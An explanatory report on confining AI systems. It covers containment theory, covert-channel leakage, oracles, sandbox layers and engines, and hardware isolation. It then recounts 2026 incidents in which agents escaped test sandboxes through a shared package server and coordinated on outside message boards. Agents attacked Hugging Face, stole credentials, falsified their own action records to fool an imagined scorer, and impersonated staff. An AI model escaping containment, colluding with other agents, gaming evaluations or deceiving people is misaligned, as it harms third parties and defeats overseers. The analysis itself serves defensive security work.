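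None of these is absurd, but each could fail. A prisoner who has never seen the lock may not be able to deduce how it works, however long it thinks. Vinge himself asks whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. Fast human-like minds may have similar limits. The masters can also keep the prisoner ignorant of its surroundings, ask it very little, or refuse to act on anything they can't check. However, today's models learn from enormous amounts of text about people and computers, so a future system might start with a good deal of information about how it is contained.

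Vinge also considers confining a machine by building strict rules into its mind. He expects that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than machines without them, and that competition would then favour the dangerous, unrestricted machines. This is a prediction about the people who build and buy AI, so even if it came true, safe confinement could be possible but rare.

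### Yampolskiy's case that control must fail

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has spent more than a decade designing ways to confine AI while doubting that they can work for long. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) tried to define the confinement problem formally and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. He claimed only that the protocol might delay harm while people benefited from the system. Alfonseca and colleagues quote his advice that nobody should let an AI out of its box under any circumstances. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) give guidelines for building sandboxes, but promise only "a certain level" of protection against leaks, manipulation and attacks from inside.

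One of his reasons is that researchers cannot fully test their security measures until a superintelligence exists, but they need working measures to develop one safely. Hot Air's *To avoid doom, humanity must build a prison for dangerous artificial intelligence* (2012) includes his description of this catch-22. It is a serious problem for anyone who wants assurance in advance. People might have to rely on the measures before knowing whether they work, but this does not show that the measures would fail.

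Yampolskiy's later claims are stronger. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) presents the unpredictability of intelligent systems as an impossibility result. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gathers arguments and evidence from several fields that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled".

The argument that unpredictable systems cannot be contained assumes that people can only control what they can predict. Chess is a counterexample. Ordinary players cannot foresee every move of a much stronger program, because if they could, they would play as well as it does. They can still be certain that it will never move a bishop like a knight, because the software around it accepts only legal moves. Containment requires limits on what a system can do, and these are often easier to establish than predictions of what it will do. The comparison is weaker for a system that advises people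 or writes their software, because no rulebook separates its acceptable outputs from its unacceptable ones.

Yampolskiy's claim also depends on the word "fully". If full control means a guarantee against every failure, he is very probably right, but by that standard nobody fully controls aircraft or power stations either. To show that partial control is useless, he would need the further premise that one failure would be catastrophic and irreversible. Many people who worry about superintelligence accept that premise, but it is a claim about how an escaped system would behave, and no theorem about computation establishes it. Yampolskiy also notes that nobody has formally established that control is possible. That is a good reason to ask developers for evidence before they build such a system, but it does not prove that the evidence cannot exist.

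### How much can leak, and how fast?

A sealed system might also leak information through one of Lampson's covert channels. Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, imagines an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. If containment meant letting no information out at all, it might be hopeless simply because finding every such channel is so difficult.

But a channel's capacity, the number of bits it can carry each second, determines how long a leak takes. The times below assume an error-free channel.

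| What leaks out | Size | At 1 bit a second | At 1,000 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 256 bits | About 4 minutes | A quarter of a second |
| A page of text (3,000 characters) | 24,000 bits | Under 7 hours | 24 seconds |
| The 731-megabyte file that agents took in July 2026 | 5.8 billion bits | 185 years | 68 days |
| A trillion-parameter model's weights (1 terabyte) | 8 trillion bits | About 250,000 years | About 250 years |

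So whether a room with a noisy fan is secure depends on what information it holds, and the same is true of limits on outgoing traffic. A bank that relied only on slowing the channel to keep a 256-bit key secret for a year would have to hold the leak below one bit every 34 hours.

Adding noise lowers the capacity, but less than one might expect. The information theorist Claude Shannon showed that if each bit has a probability *p* of arriving flipped, it carries at most 1 + *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* + (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*) bits of information. With 11 per cent of the bits flipped, this comes to about half a bit, so the key takes about eight and a half minutes to leak instead of four. With 40 per cent flipped, the signal would look almost random to a casual observer, but the key could still leak in about two and a half hours. The capacity reaches zero only when half the bits arrive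 flipped, because the output then has no connection with the input.

Making the secret expire is often easier. If the bank replaces its key every day, a channel slower than about one bit every five and a half minutes can't leak the whole key before it becomes useless. Weights are harder to replace, but they are so large that a slow channel would take a long time to leak them. A covert channel also needs a receiver, so Morse code sent through fan noise leaks nothing unless a person or device outside is listening.

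Limiting a channel's capacity offers much less protection against a message that works by influencing its reader. Advice that leads a guard to open the door, as in Vinge's story, might fit on less than a page. The system also doesn't need a hidden channel to give advice that people have asked for.

### A system that only answers questions

The oracle proposal tries to narrow that permitted channel. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. It would have no tools, accounts or robots, and people would decide what to do with its answers.

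Yampolskiy suggested a stricter version that answers only yes or no. A single question then has two possible outcomes, what people do if the answer is yes and what they do if it is no, and they can examine both before they ask. Twenty such questions allow 2<sup>20</sup> different series of answers, or about a million, which is too many to examine one by one. A page of free text allows up to 2<sup>24,000</sup> different answers. The operators would also have to release each answer at a fixed time, because otherwise the length of the delay could carry information.

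Each limit on the oracle's answers also makes it less useful. Getting a page-long explanation one bit at a time would take thousands of questions. Alfonseca and colleagues call this balance between security and usefulness a crucial concern for every containment method.

In their oracle proposal, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, explains that people could fall into traps, be manipulated or come to depend on the system. It still describes oracles as "strictly safer" than general AIs and recommends further precautions.

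Another objection is that an oracle may not be as passive as it looks. Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* describes the argument that an oracle has to select its correct beliefs from many incorrect ones, and that this selection is itself goal-directed optimisation. This does not show that the system would try to affect anything outside the box. But a system that selects strongly for correct answers could do better with more computing power or easier questions, and a sufficiently capable one might find ways to get them through its answers.

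Bostrom has suggested running several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only when all of them agree. This would catch independent errors and deceptions, but it would be less useful if the oracles could coordinate, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 after the company had tried to keep them apart.

An oracle is safest when people can check its answer without trusting it. If someone asks for the factors of a large number, a pocket computer can confirm the answer by multiplying them together. Simple software can also verify a mathematical proof if it is written in a suitable form. But someone who asks whether a new drug is safe would have to run the trials anyway or trust the oracle's answer.

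## How does a sandbox hold an AI agent, and how strong is it?

A sandbox holds an agent with one or more layers of software or hardware, each of which can block actions the agent attempts. Engineers have used the main kinds of isolation software for years, and these have a good record. The failures that Anthropic and OpenAI have described came mostly through things people added so the agent could do useful work, such as a package server or a list of approved websites. The isolation software's good record may not last against agents that are good at finding flaws, and even a tiny chance of failure adds up over many thousands of runs.

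### One script and six layers

Suppose the coding agent tests its repair by running a script, and the script tries to open a payroll file and send it to an outside server. Like any ordinary program, the script can do these things only through requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls every program's access to the disk and network. These requests are called system calls, and most sandboxing works by intercepting them or limiting which ones succeed.

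Operating-system rules are the simplest layer. If the agent tries to read a payroll folder, the kernel checks whether the agent's account has permission and returns an error if it doesn't. On Linux, the kernel can also block whole types of system call with a filter called seccomp.

A container gives the script a restricted view of the machine. Linux namespaces hide other processes, files and networks, as The Stack explains, and control groups cap the processor time and memory the script can use. The payroll folder does not appear inside the container, so the script cannot find the file.

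A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, is a program that imitates a kernel and receives the script's system calls. It handles most of them itself and passes only a limited set to the real kernel. An attacker would have to defeat the imitation and then the real kernel.

A virtual machine has its own complete kernel and simulated hardware, and the processor keeps the virtual machine's memory separate from everything else. The script could take full control of that kernel and still find only the files that people had put into the virtual machine. A program called a hypervisor runs the virtual machine on the host, the real computer underneath, and can discard the outgoing message.

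If the agent runs on separate hardware, the payroll file is on a different computer. An air gap goes further. No network connects the agent's computer to any other, so the message cannot leave, no matter what the software does.

| Layer | What the agent's code still shares with the outside | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | The host's kernel, apart from the blocked calls | Almost no speed, but someone has to write the right rules |
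| Container | The host's kernel | A short start-up, then nearly full speed |
| User-space kernel | The imitation kernel and the small part of the real one behind it | Slower system calls, and some software will not run |
| Virtual machine | The processor, the hypervisor, and any shared folders or connections | Memory and starting time for a second operating system |
| Separate hardware | Network and management connections | A whole computer, which stands idle when the agent does |
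| Air gap | Whatever people carry in and out, and physical covert channels | No live downloads, web access or remote help |

A container alone may not hold a capable model. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a benchmark in which leading models escaped from containers that testers had deliberately weakened. Engineers therefore usually stack several of these layers.

A layer's strength also depends on where it does its checking. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined OpenClaw and three similar agents, all popular, open-source and run on people's own computers. In all four, the program that decided which files the agent could open ran with the same privileges as the program that processed incoming messages, so an attacker who took over the message-processing program would also control the file check. Operating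 systems avoid this by putting the check in the kernel, where ordinary programs cannot alter it. Several of the agents' protections failed against attackers with only modest abilities. Pirch and colleagues think that well-known operating-system techniques would fix many of the flaws, but that some things people want from these agents would remain insecure by design.

### Anthropic's three designs

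Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes three products with three different sandboxes. In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container that lasts only for that session. The user's computer is never at risk, but Claude has no lasting workspace and cannot reach the user's files.

Claude Code, the programming tool, runs on the user's computer and needs access to real projects. At first it asked permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users soon began approving these requests without paying much attention, so Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox. Inside it, Claude can read files but write only in its workspace, and it has no network access unless the user grants it. Permission prompts fell by 84 per cent. This shows how many prompts a fixed boundary can replace,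 but it doesn't measure how safe the sandbox is.

Claude Cowork is for office workers, many of whom could not judge whether a command is safe, so its boundary does not depend on their approval. It uses a virtual machine that can access only the folder the user selects, and the user's passwords stay outside. In the first version, the program that directs Claude also ran inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the product stopped working. Anthropic moved that program out, and now only code runs inside. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and addresses the code can reach. Customers' security software still could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine, and their administrators now get logs afterwards instead of a live view.

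These boundaries matter most when the model has no reason to refuse. In a February 2026 test, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the legitimate user and looked like routine work, so only a limit on file access or outgoing traffic would have stopped the transfer.

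But a sandbox that limits outgoing traffic can still leak data through the addresses it allows. Cowork's list of approved addresses had to include Anthropic's own server, since the product cannot work without it. An outside party reported that a malicious file in the workspace could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to a stranger's account on that server. The sandbox allowed the upload because the server was on the list. Anthropic has since restricted Cowork to requests that belong to the user's own session. It had seen the list as a set of places Claude may contact, but now sees each entry as permission to use every function available there. Allowing the coding agent to reach its package server likewise gives it access to every function on that server.

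The filter that failed was one Anthropic had written itself. Anthropic reports that the hypervisors, gVisor and system-call filters held across all three products, while flaws appeared in the company's own work around them. Three other flaws were in Claude Code's start-up, which acted on a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the project. A plausible explanation is that the standard parts are older, so skilled attackers have spent years looking for flaws in them and their makers have fixed the ones that were found.

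The same evidence somewhat overstates the strength of the standard parts. An attacker who finds an easier way through has no need to attack them, so they may go untested for years. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent ran code in sandboxes at the cloud company Modal. Willison (2026), a software developer's weblog, reproduces a statement by Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, that a customer had left an entry point open to the whole internet and that Modal's isolation was not compromised. If so, the agent had no need to attack the isolation, which limits what one can conclude about its strength from the incident.

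### How do sandbox engines compare?

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares the isolation of five products on six measures: how much of the host each exposes, what information it leaks, how many extra defences it accepts, its record of published flaws, how quickly it receives fixes, and how thoroughly its makers test it with malformed input. Three of the products use microVMs, which are stripped-down virtual machines that start quickly. The table gives some of the results.

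| Product | Kind of engine | Different host system calls used in a heavy test | Risky functions within reach, out of 14 | How current the engine is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 8 | 12 | Last updated in February 2025 |
| E2B | MicroVM | 13 | 7 | Default version 399 days old; hosted version unknown |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM | 25 | 11 | Updated every one to three months |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 41 | 5 | Updated continuously |
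| Daytona | Container | 62 | 11 | Comes with a current version of Docker |

An engine that uses fewer host system calls has fewer places where a flaw can matter. By that measure, all the microVMs did better than gVisor, which did better than the container. The products rank differently on the 14 risky functions, which past attacks have relied on, and Arrakis drops from best to worst. Andronchik and Lokhmakov chose not to combine their measures into one score, which seems right, since buyers have different worries.

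An attacker cannot necessarily exploit every function within reach, and 12 reachable functions in a microVM may be less serious than 11 in a container. In a microVM, the function may belong to the virtual machine's own kernel, so an attacker who exploits it must still get past the hypervisor. Daytona's sandbox uses the host's kernel directly.

How quickly a product updates its engine may matter more than which kind of engine it uses. When researchers and engine makers coordinated the announcement of a flaw, the makers typically had a fix ready the same day. Products then took anywhere from no time to more than 471 days to adopt a newer engine. Someone who chooses a strong engine but never updates it may be running an agent in a sandbox with publicly documented flaws.

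The engine inside Microsandbox has no published vulnerabilities, but that may be because few people have looked, not because it has few flaws. No academic study has examined it, and it has no public programme of testing with malformed input. None of the microVM products has continuous public testing of this kind.

The comparison used default settings on one type of machine. It did not test attacks on the software that manages sandboxes or escapes that use unpublished flaws. It therefore provides little evidence about the services and filters around an engine, where Anthropic had trouble.

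### Can engineers prove that a sandbox has no flaws?

Testing can miss a flaw that a proof would find. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos model left its sandbox during a test. In response, *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (Blain, 2026) proposed that same month that developers mathematically verify sandbox code before putting a model inside.

Blain's tool, COBALT, looks for arithmetic errors. A 32-bit number can be at most 4,294,967,295, after which it wraps round to zero like a car's mileage counter. If a program calculates how much memory to reserve for *n* items of 16 bytes each, a large enough *n* makes the result wrap round. The program then reserves too little memory and later writes data past the end of it. COBALT turns the calculation into a formula and uses an automatic solver to check whether any value of *n* causes this. Without a limit on *n*, the solver finds an example.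 If the program rejects any *n* above 268,435,455, the largest possible result is 2<sup>32</sup> − 16, which fits, and the solver proves that no permitted value can wrap.

This kind of narrow property can be proved despite the halting problem. COBALT has found errors in four widely used pieces of software, none of them an AI sandbox. The developers of wolfSSL, an encryption library, merged a fix, although nobody confirmed that the error was a security risk. A maintainer of the messaging software Mosquitto acknowledged another report. The other two are NASA flight software, and the paper lists those findings only as disclosed to NASA.

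The link to Mythos is much weaker. Blain had no access to Anthropic's sandbox code, and Anthropic has not said what kind of flaw the model used. Blain argues that COBALT would have been expected to find the flaw if the flaw was an arithmetic error of a type COBALT covers, in source code it can read. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the flaw met these conditions. The paper proposes three further layers, to check an agent's actions, its messages and its behaviour while running. Blain has written code for them but has not shown that the full set can contain an AI agent.

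COBALT checks short extracts, so a result may not hold for the whole program, and Blain does not know how often it raises false alarms. More complete proofs exist, such as the verification of the whole of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, but that took researchers a great deal of work. Even a perfect proof only shows that software does what its specification requires. Cowork's filter, for example, was working as specified when it allowed traffic to an approved address.

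### Guillotine

Most sandboxes run the agent and the software that confines it on the same processor. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes hardware that separates them. Some processor cores would run only the model's code, and others would run only the hypervisor, the software that confines the model. The model's cores would have no wires to the hypervisor's memory, so the model could not read that memory even if it found a flaw in the software. The hypervisor's cores could pause the model, inspect its memory and cut its power.

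To contact a server, the coding agent on such a machine would write its request to a small area of shared memory. The hypervisor would read the request and, if it seemed reasonable, contact the server itself and return the answer. The model would go through the same process to reach storage and even the chips that do most of its calculation. It also could not create new executable code on its own cores, a restriction that Mickens and colleagues intend as a barrier to self-improvement.

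The design has six levels of isolation. At the first, normal operation, the model can use its connections under supervision. The second level restricts those connections, the third cuts them but leaves the model's memory open to inspection, and the fourth turns off the power and physically disconnects the cables. At the fifth, machinery damages the cables so that someone has to replace them by hand. The sixth destroys the whole installation by fire, flooding or electromagnetic pulse. If the hypervisor and the control console lose contact, the machine goes offline automatically.

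Seven administrators would oversee the system. Five would have to agree to loosen the isolation, but any three could tighten it. A model that won over four of them could not free itself, and the other three could still lock it down. If it won over a fifth, it could free itself, and the remaining two would be too few to lock it down.

Nobody has reported building Guillotine. It would require new processors, and the paper includes no prototype or speed measurements. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), which Mickens directs, describes the design as air-gapped, but at its normal isolation level the model can exchange data with the outside through the hypervisor. This access makes the model useful, but it also leaves the problem Anthropic met: something has to decide whether a request to an approved server is reasonable. In Guillotine, a "misbehavior detector" would make such decisions, but the paper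 mostly leaves open how it would work. Guillotine's hypervisors would refuse connections from one another to keep models from collaborating, but two models could still leave notes on a server that both could use.

### Are virtual machines enough?

In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits doubts that ordinary virtual machines are still strong enough. It points out that a useful virtual machine has to share software with its host, pass files in and out, let people see its screen and usually have some network access. For a long time, experts would have said that an agent could not escape through any of these. That is less certain if the agent can find new flaws in software, because a hypervisor is software too.

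An incident in July 2026 provides only partial evidence of how strong sandboxes are. According to OpenAI, on 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its test sandbox and tried to reach the internet. The company's network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent then got out through the package server, which had its own internet connection. The container failed, but the hypervisor apparently was not attacked. The decisive weakness was in the package server, which OpenAI had provided for convenience.

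OpenAI's changes address each of these points. High-risk model code must now run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with separate network controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster of computers. OpenAI bars high-risk work from reaching the live internet, even indirectly through another service, and may allow it only saved web pages. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services, and adding controls to stop a compromised program from changing its own network boundary. It is also building tools that use its own models to attack the sandboxes regularly and find flaws first.

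According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, OpenAI also made the changes because internal tests had suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the work significantly delayed research, and in late August some projects were still waiting for upgrades. It also says the company had "tested and validated" the earlier sandbox, so OpenAI's confidence in the new one needs support from tests by people outside the company.

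### How small does the chance of a breach have to be?

If every run has the same independent chance *p* of a breach, the chance of at least one breach in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A sandbox with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a breach per run has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one breach over 100,000 runs. The 1,200 agents on the July message board would reach that many runs in 12 weeks at one run each per day. To keep the total risk over those runs to 1 per cent, the chance per run must be about 1 in 10 million.

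Showing that a sandbox is that good is harder still. Even 30 million runs without a breach would support the claim with only 95 per cent confidence, because a sandbox that fails on average once in 10 million runs would still have a 5 per cent chance of completing them all without a failure. Those runs would also be evidence only about the models and tasks involved, and a more capable model might find a flaw that the earlier ones missed. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that a claim can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it depends on. By that rule, millions of runs without a breach by an ordinary coding agent cannot make up for a lack of tests with an agent that is trying to get out.

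Real runs are not independent either. In Anthropic's figures for attacks that hide instructions in what a model reads, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 9.5 per cent, but the measured rate was 5 to 6 per cent, even though the attackers adapted as they went. Probably some targets were so hard that further attempts achieved little. Sandboxes may behave similarly, since a flaw is present either on every run or on none. This lowers the chance of any breach, but makes the first breach unlikely to be the last, especially if agents can tell one another what they found.

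The usual remedy is to add layers. If two layers each fail once in 1,000 runs, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same run about once in a million runs. Over 100,000 runs, the risk of a breach is about 10 per cent.

If one in ten of each layer's failures comes from a flaw that both share, the two layers fail together about once in 10,000 runs, a hundred times as often as before. At least one breach in 100,000 runs is then almost certain. A third layer with the same flaw would barely lower that rate.

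Different layers of a sandbox can share a flaw. A container and a seccomp filter both rely on the host's kernel, and two firewalls are no better than one if both trust the same package server. OpenAI's two new network controls will be most useful if they run different software, accept different passwords and have different people configuring them. Even then, the same agent could attack both, and a model that is better at finding flaws is more likely to defeat them.

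## What happened when AI agents left their test environments in 2026?

In 2026, AI agents at several organisations reached real computers and websites without authorisation, mostly while trying to complete a test. In the largest case, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, although nobody had told them to leave their sandboxes or attack a company. Some incidents began with a misconfiguration, in which people had left open a boundary they believed was closed. Others involved a breach, in which agents defeated an active boundary. The Hugging Face case had elements of both, and people still disagree about whether it reveals more about OpenAI's sandbox or its models.

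### The test and its boundaries

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known security flaw and asks it to build a working attack using that flaw. A successful attack lets the agent read a secret string, called a flag, which it submits as proof. According to Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the incident for METR, the instructions made clear that agents could use only the specified flaw.

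OpenAI intended each agent to work in its own container, cut off from the other agents and the internet. But agents in separate containers shared the same package server, which they could contact to install software. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that stop its public products from helping with dangerous hacking. It also let some agents work for far longer than those products allow. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's persistent research prototype, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

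### From a note in May to an attack in July

The trouble began during training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed, but it left a file there in the process. The earliest file an agent is known to have written there dates from 20 April. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file of protein data guessed that another agent might have it and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own.

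OpenAI's staff saw signs of the agents' activity three times before the attack on Hugging Face. On 26 May, around the time agents first got onto the internet through the package server, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and found agents using the package server both as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents had taken administrator control of the server on 26 June. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the server, and the staff who investigated on 5 July discovered the takeover and shut the server down.

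OpenAI rebuilt the server, stopped giving new agents its shared password, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. It had dealt with the flaw that gave agents administrator control, but the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not realised that the message board mattered. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. If the staff on call had stopped the test for good on 27 June, it would have ended two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face.

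Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. By then, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on the test. That evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible started the main message board by posting a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

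On 10 July, an agent found 14 of Hugging Face users' working access keys in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, agents obtained private files from a Hugging Face server, and in the afternoon they began running their own commands on the company's machines. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several clusters of computers.

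At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators. The investigators suspect an outside process ended these runs but do not know what it was, so nobody can tell how far the agents would otherwise have gone. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network led its staff to begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. The following day they found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and the two companies worked out they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed it on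 21 July, 70 days after the note about the protein file.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Soon after starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. However, they had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would check how they obtained the flag and fail any agent that cheated. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have got full marks without Hugging Face by submitting the flags they already had.

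Hundreds of agents instead worked on ways to deceive the scorer they imagined. Some tried falsifying the records of their own actions, which they expected the scorer to read. Others hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier runs that would show how the scoring worked. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find the solutions online, which would be a simpler kind of cheating. The investigators' explanation fits the facts better, because agents that could already generate the flags had little use for the solutions, and because it draws on what the agents wrote while planning the attack.

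In those writings, agents also stated that the attack was outside the task and unethical. They joined anyway because they expected the results to help the group's cheating research and were generally inclined to help other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon took part. While it was active, one agent sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments on the board. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent a total of 429 signed messages.

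Much of the cooperation was clumsy. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a plan and went ahead when none did. Several agents claimed to have found patterns in how their containers reset, but later resets contradicted these claims. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period Wijk and colleagues studied.

### Impossible tasks and missing safeguards

Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 (about 22 per cent) have never been solved by any model. Yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An agent with an impossible task could not finish it and stop, so it had a reason to keep looking for another way. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when they were allowed to reason for longer.

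A task that no model has solved may still be possible. The test's creators estimate that between 30 and 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. That would be at least 269 tasks, more than the 198 that no model solved, perhaps because models obtained some of the flags by other routes. Impossible tasks also occur outside hacking tests. The spreadsheet task of 8 May was impossible only because the agent could not open a few links, and people give agents tasks like that every day.

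The missing safeguards probably also mattered a great deal. After the incident, OpenAI tested how readily agents attack computers outside their task. Such attacks could become more than 100 times rarer when the agents ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Both results are OpenAI's own. The company called some of these experiments preliminary, and it already knew what its monitoring had to catch.

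A hundredfold reduction may still be too small when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If it applied evenly, it would reduce 700 attackers to seven, and a single agent found the access keys that made the Hugging Face break-in possible. OpenAI also could not have left every filter on, because the filters would have flagged the agents' ordinary answers to the test. A developer has to let a model try to hack to learn how well it can, so the sandbox matters more in such tests than it does for a public product.

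### The damage and the gaps in the record

At Hugging Face, agents ran commands on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and read parts of some private datasets. They took passwords and keys for the company's cloud accounts, internal messaging and private network. They also altered one of its private code repositories and proposed a change, which never reached a released product. The agents used an account and a program belonging to customers of two other companies. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or on its products.

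On 19 July, agents took control of a research computing cluster at OpenAI and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, as saying in November that the agents took control of "a large part of OpenAI". OpenAI's own account supports a narrower claim, that agents controlled one research cluster and could read the keys to several services connected to it.

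Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI or from investigators who worked on its premises with records it supplied. Wijk and colleagues agreed to examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the first notes in May and the takeover of 19 July. They could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their report, but they state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it.

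The investigators had the records of about 1,300 agents, which they estimate cover a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. Most of these records were too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. The basic facts of the attack are well established, because Hugging Face and OpenAI each found the same passwords and outside account in their own investigations. The details of what the agents intended are less certain.

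### Notes on a German wiki

OpenAI's agents had been using outside websites as message boards for weeks before the attack. From 11 May to 2 July, they wrote to one another on DseWiki, a little-known German-language wiki about programming. TechSpot reports that outside researchers catalogued 14,666 edits there, under 3,103 agent names. The earliest edits date from the day before the note about the protein file. The researchers believe the agents were doing timed exercises on the web. OpenAI had apparently allowed them only to read pages, but they found a way to write as well and used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

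SiliconANGLE reports that a moderator of the wiki discovered the messages in June and began deleting them, and that the agents responded by making backup pages. The researchers, quoted in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), found that activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI learned of it, probably because the company stepped in. They uncovered the episode only in late August, and OpenAI has since acknowledged it.

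Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers then searched for similar traces and kept finding new sites, the first within hours of the original news report. The sites included a high-school teacher's chemistry pages and the personal websites of Polish technology workers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. OpenAI told ITPro that the Hugging Face attack was still the most serious incident it knew of. That seems right in terms of harm, but the wiki shows that agents were looking for ways to write to one another during exercises that did not ask them to hack anything.

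### Cases at other organisations

The Hindustan Times summarises four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, all in tests where people had mistakenly connected its models to the internet. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside system and read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed. Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded users' data and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off, and Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real systems installed.

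A test's fictional target can turn out to be real through an ordinary oversight. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test in which a model had to help a malicious employee steal data from an invented company. Irregular, which builds such tests, normally checks that invented names are not in use, but this one matched a real domain. People believed the test was offline, which would have made the match harmless. But MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration had connected the test to the internet, and that a model broke into the real website and used the passwords it found there.

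UK AISI also had an incident in one of its own tests. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, and it contained the problem about an hour after discovering it. The institute had run one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, which Scientific American attributes to Mythos 5, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by deceiving one of its maintainers, who rejected the code. UK AISI said these attempts were unsuccessful, according to CRN's *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*.

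The most detailed case since the summer is an experiment on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, run by the safety company Trajectory Labs rather than Google. On 20 October, Trajectory Labs asked some 40 Gemini agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and told them never to stop or give up. The agents began searching the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for administrators' passwords and test records. Epoch AI noticed them and opened a "hotline" where they could write to its staff. According to IT之家's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控*, the agents sent 487 messages in three hours, some written as if by Epoch AI employees, and made 36,411 requests to an address that researchers had set up for them.

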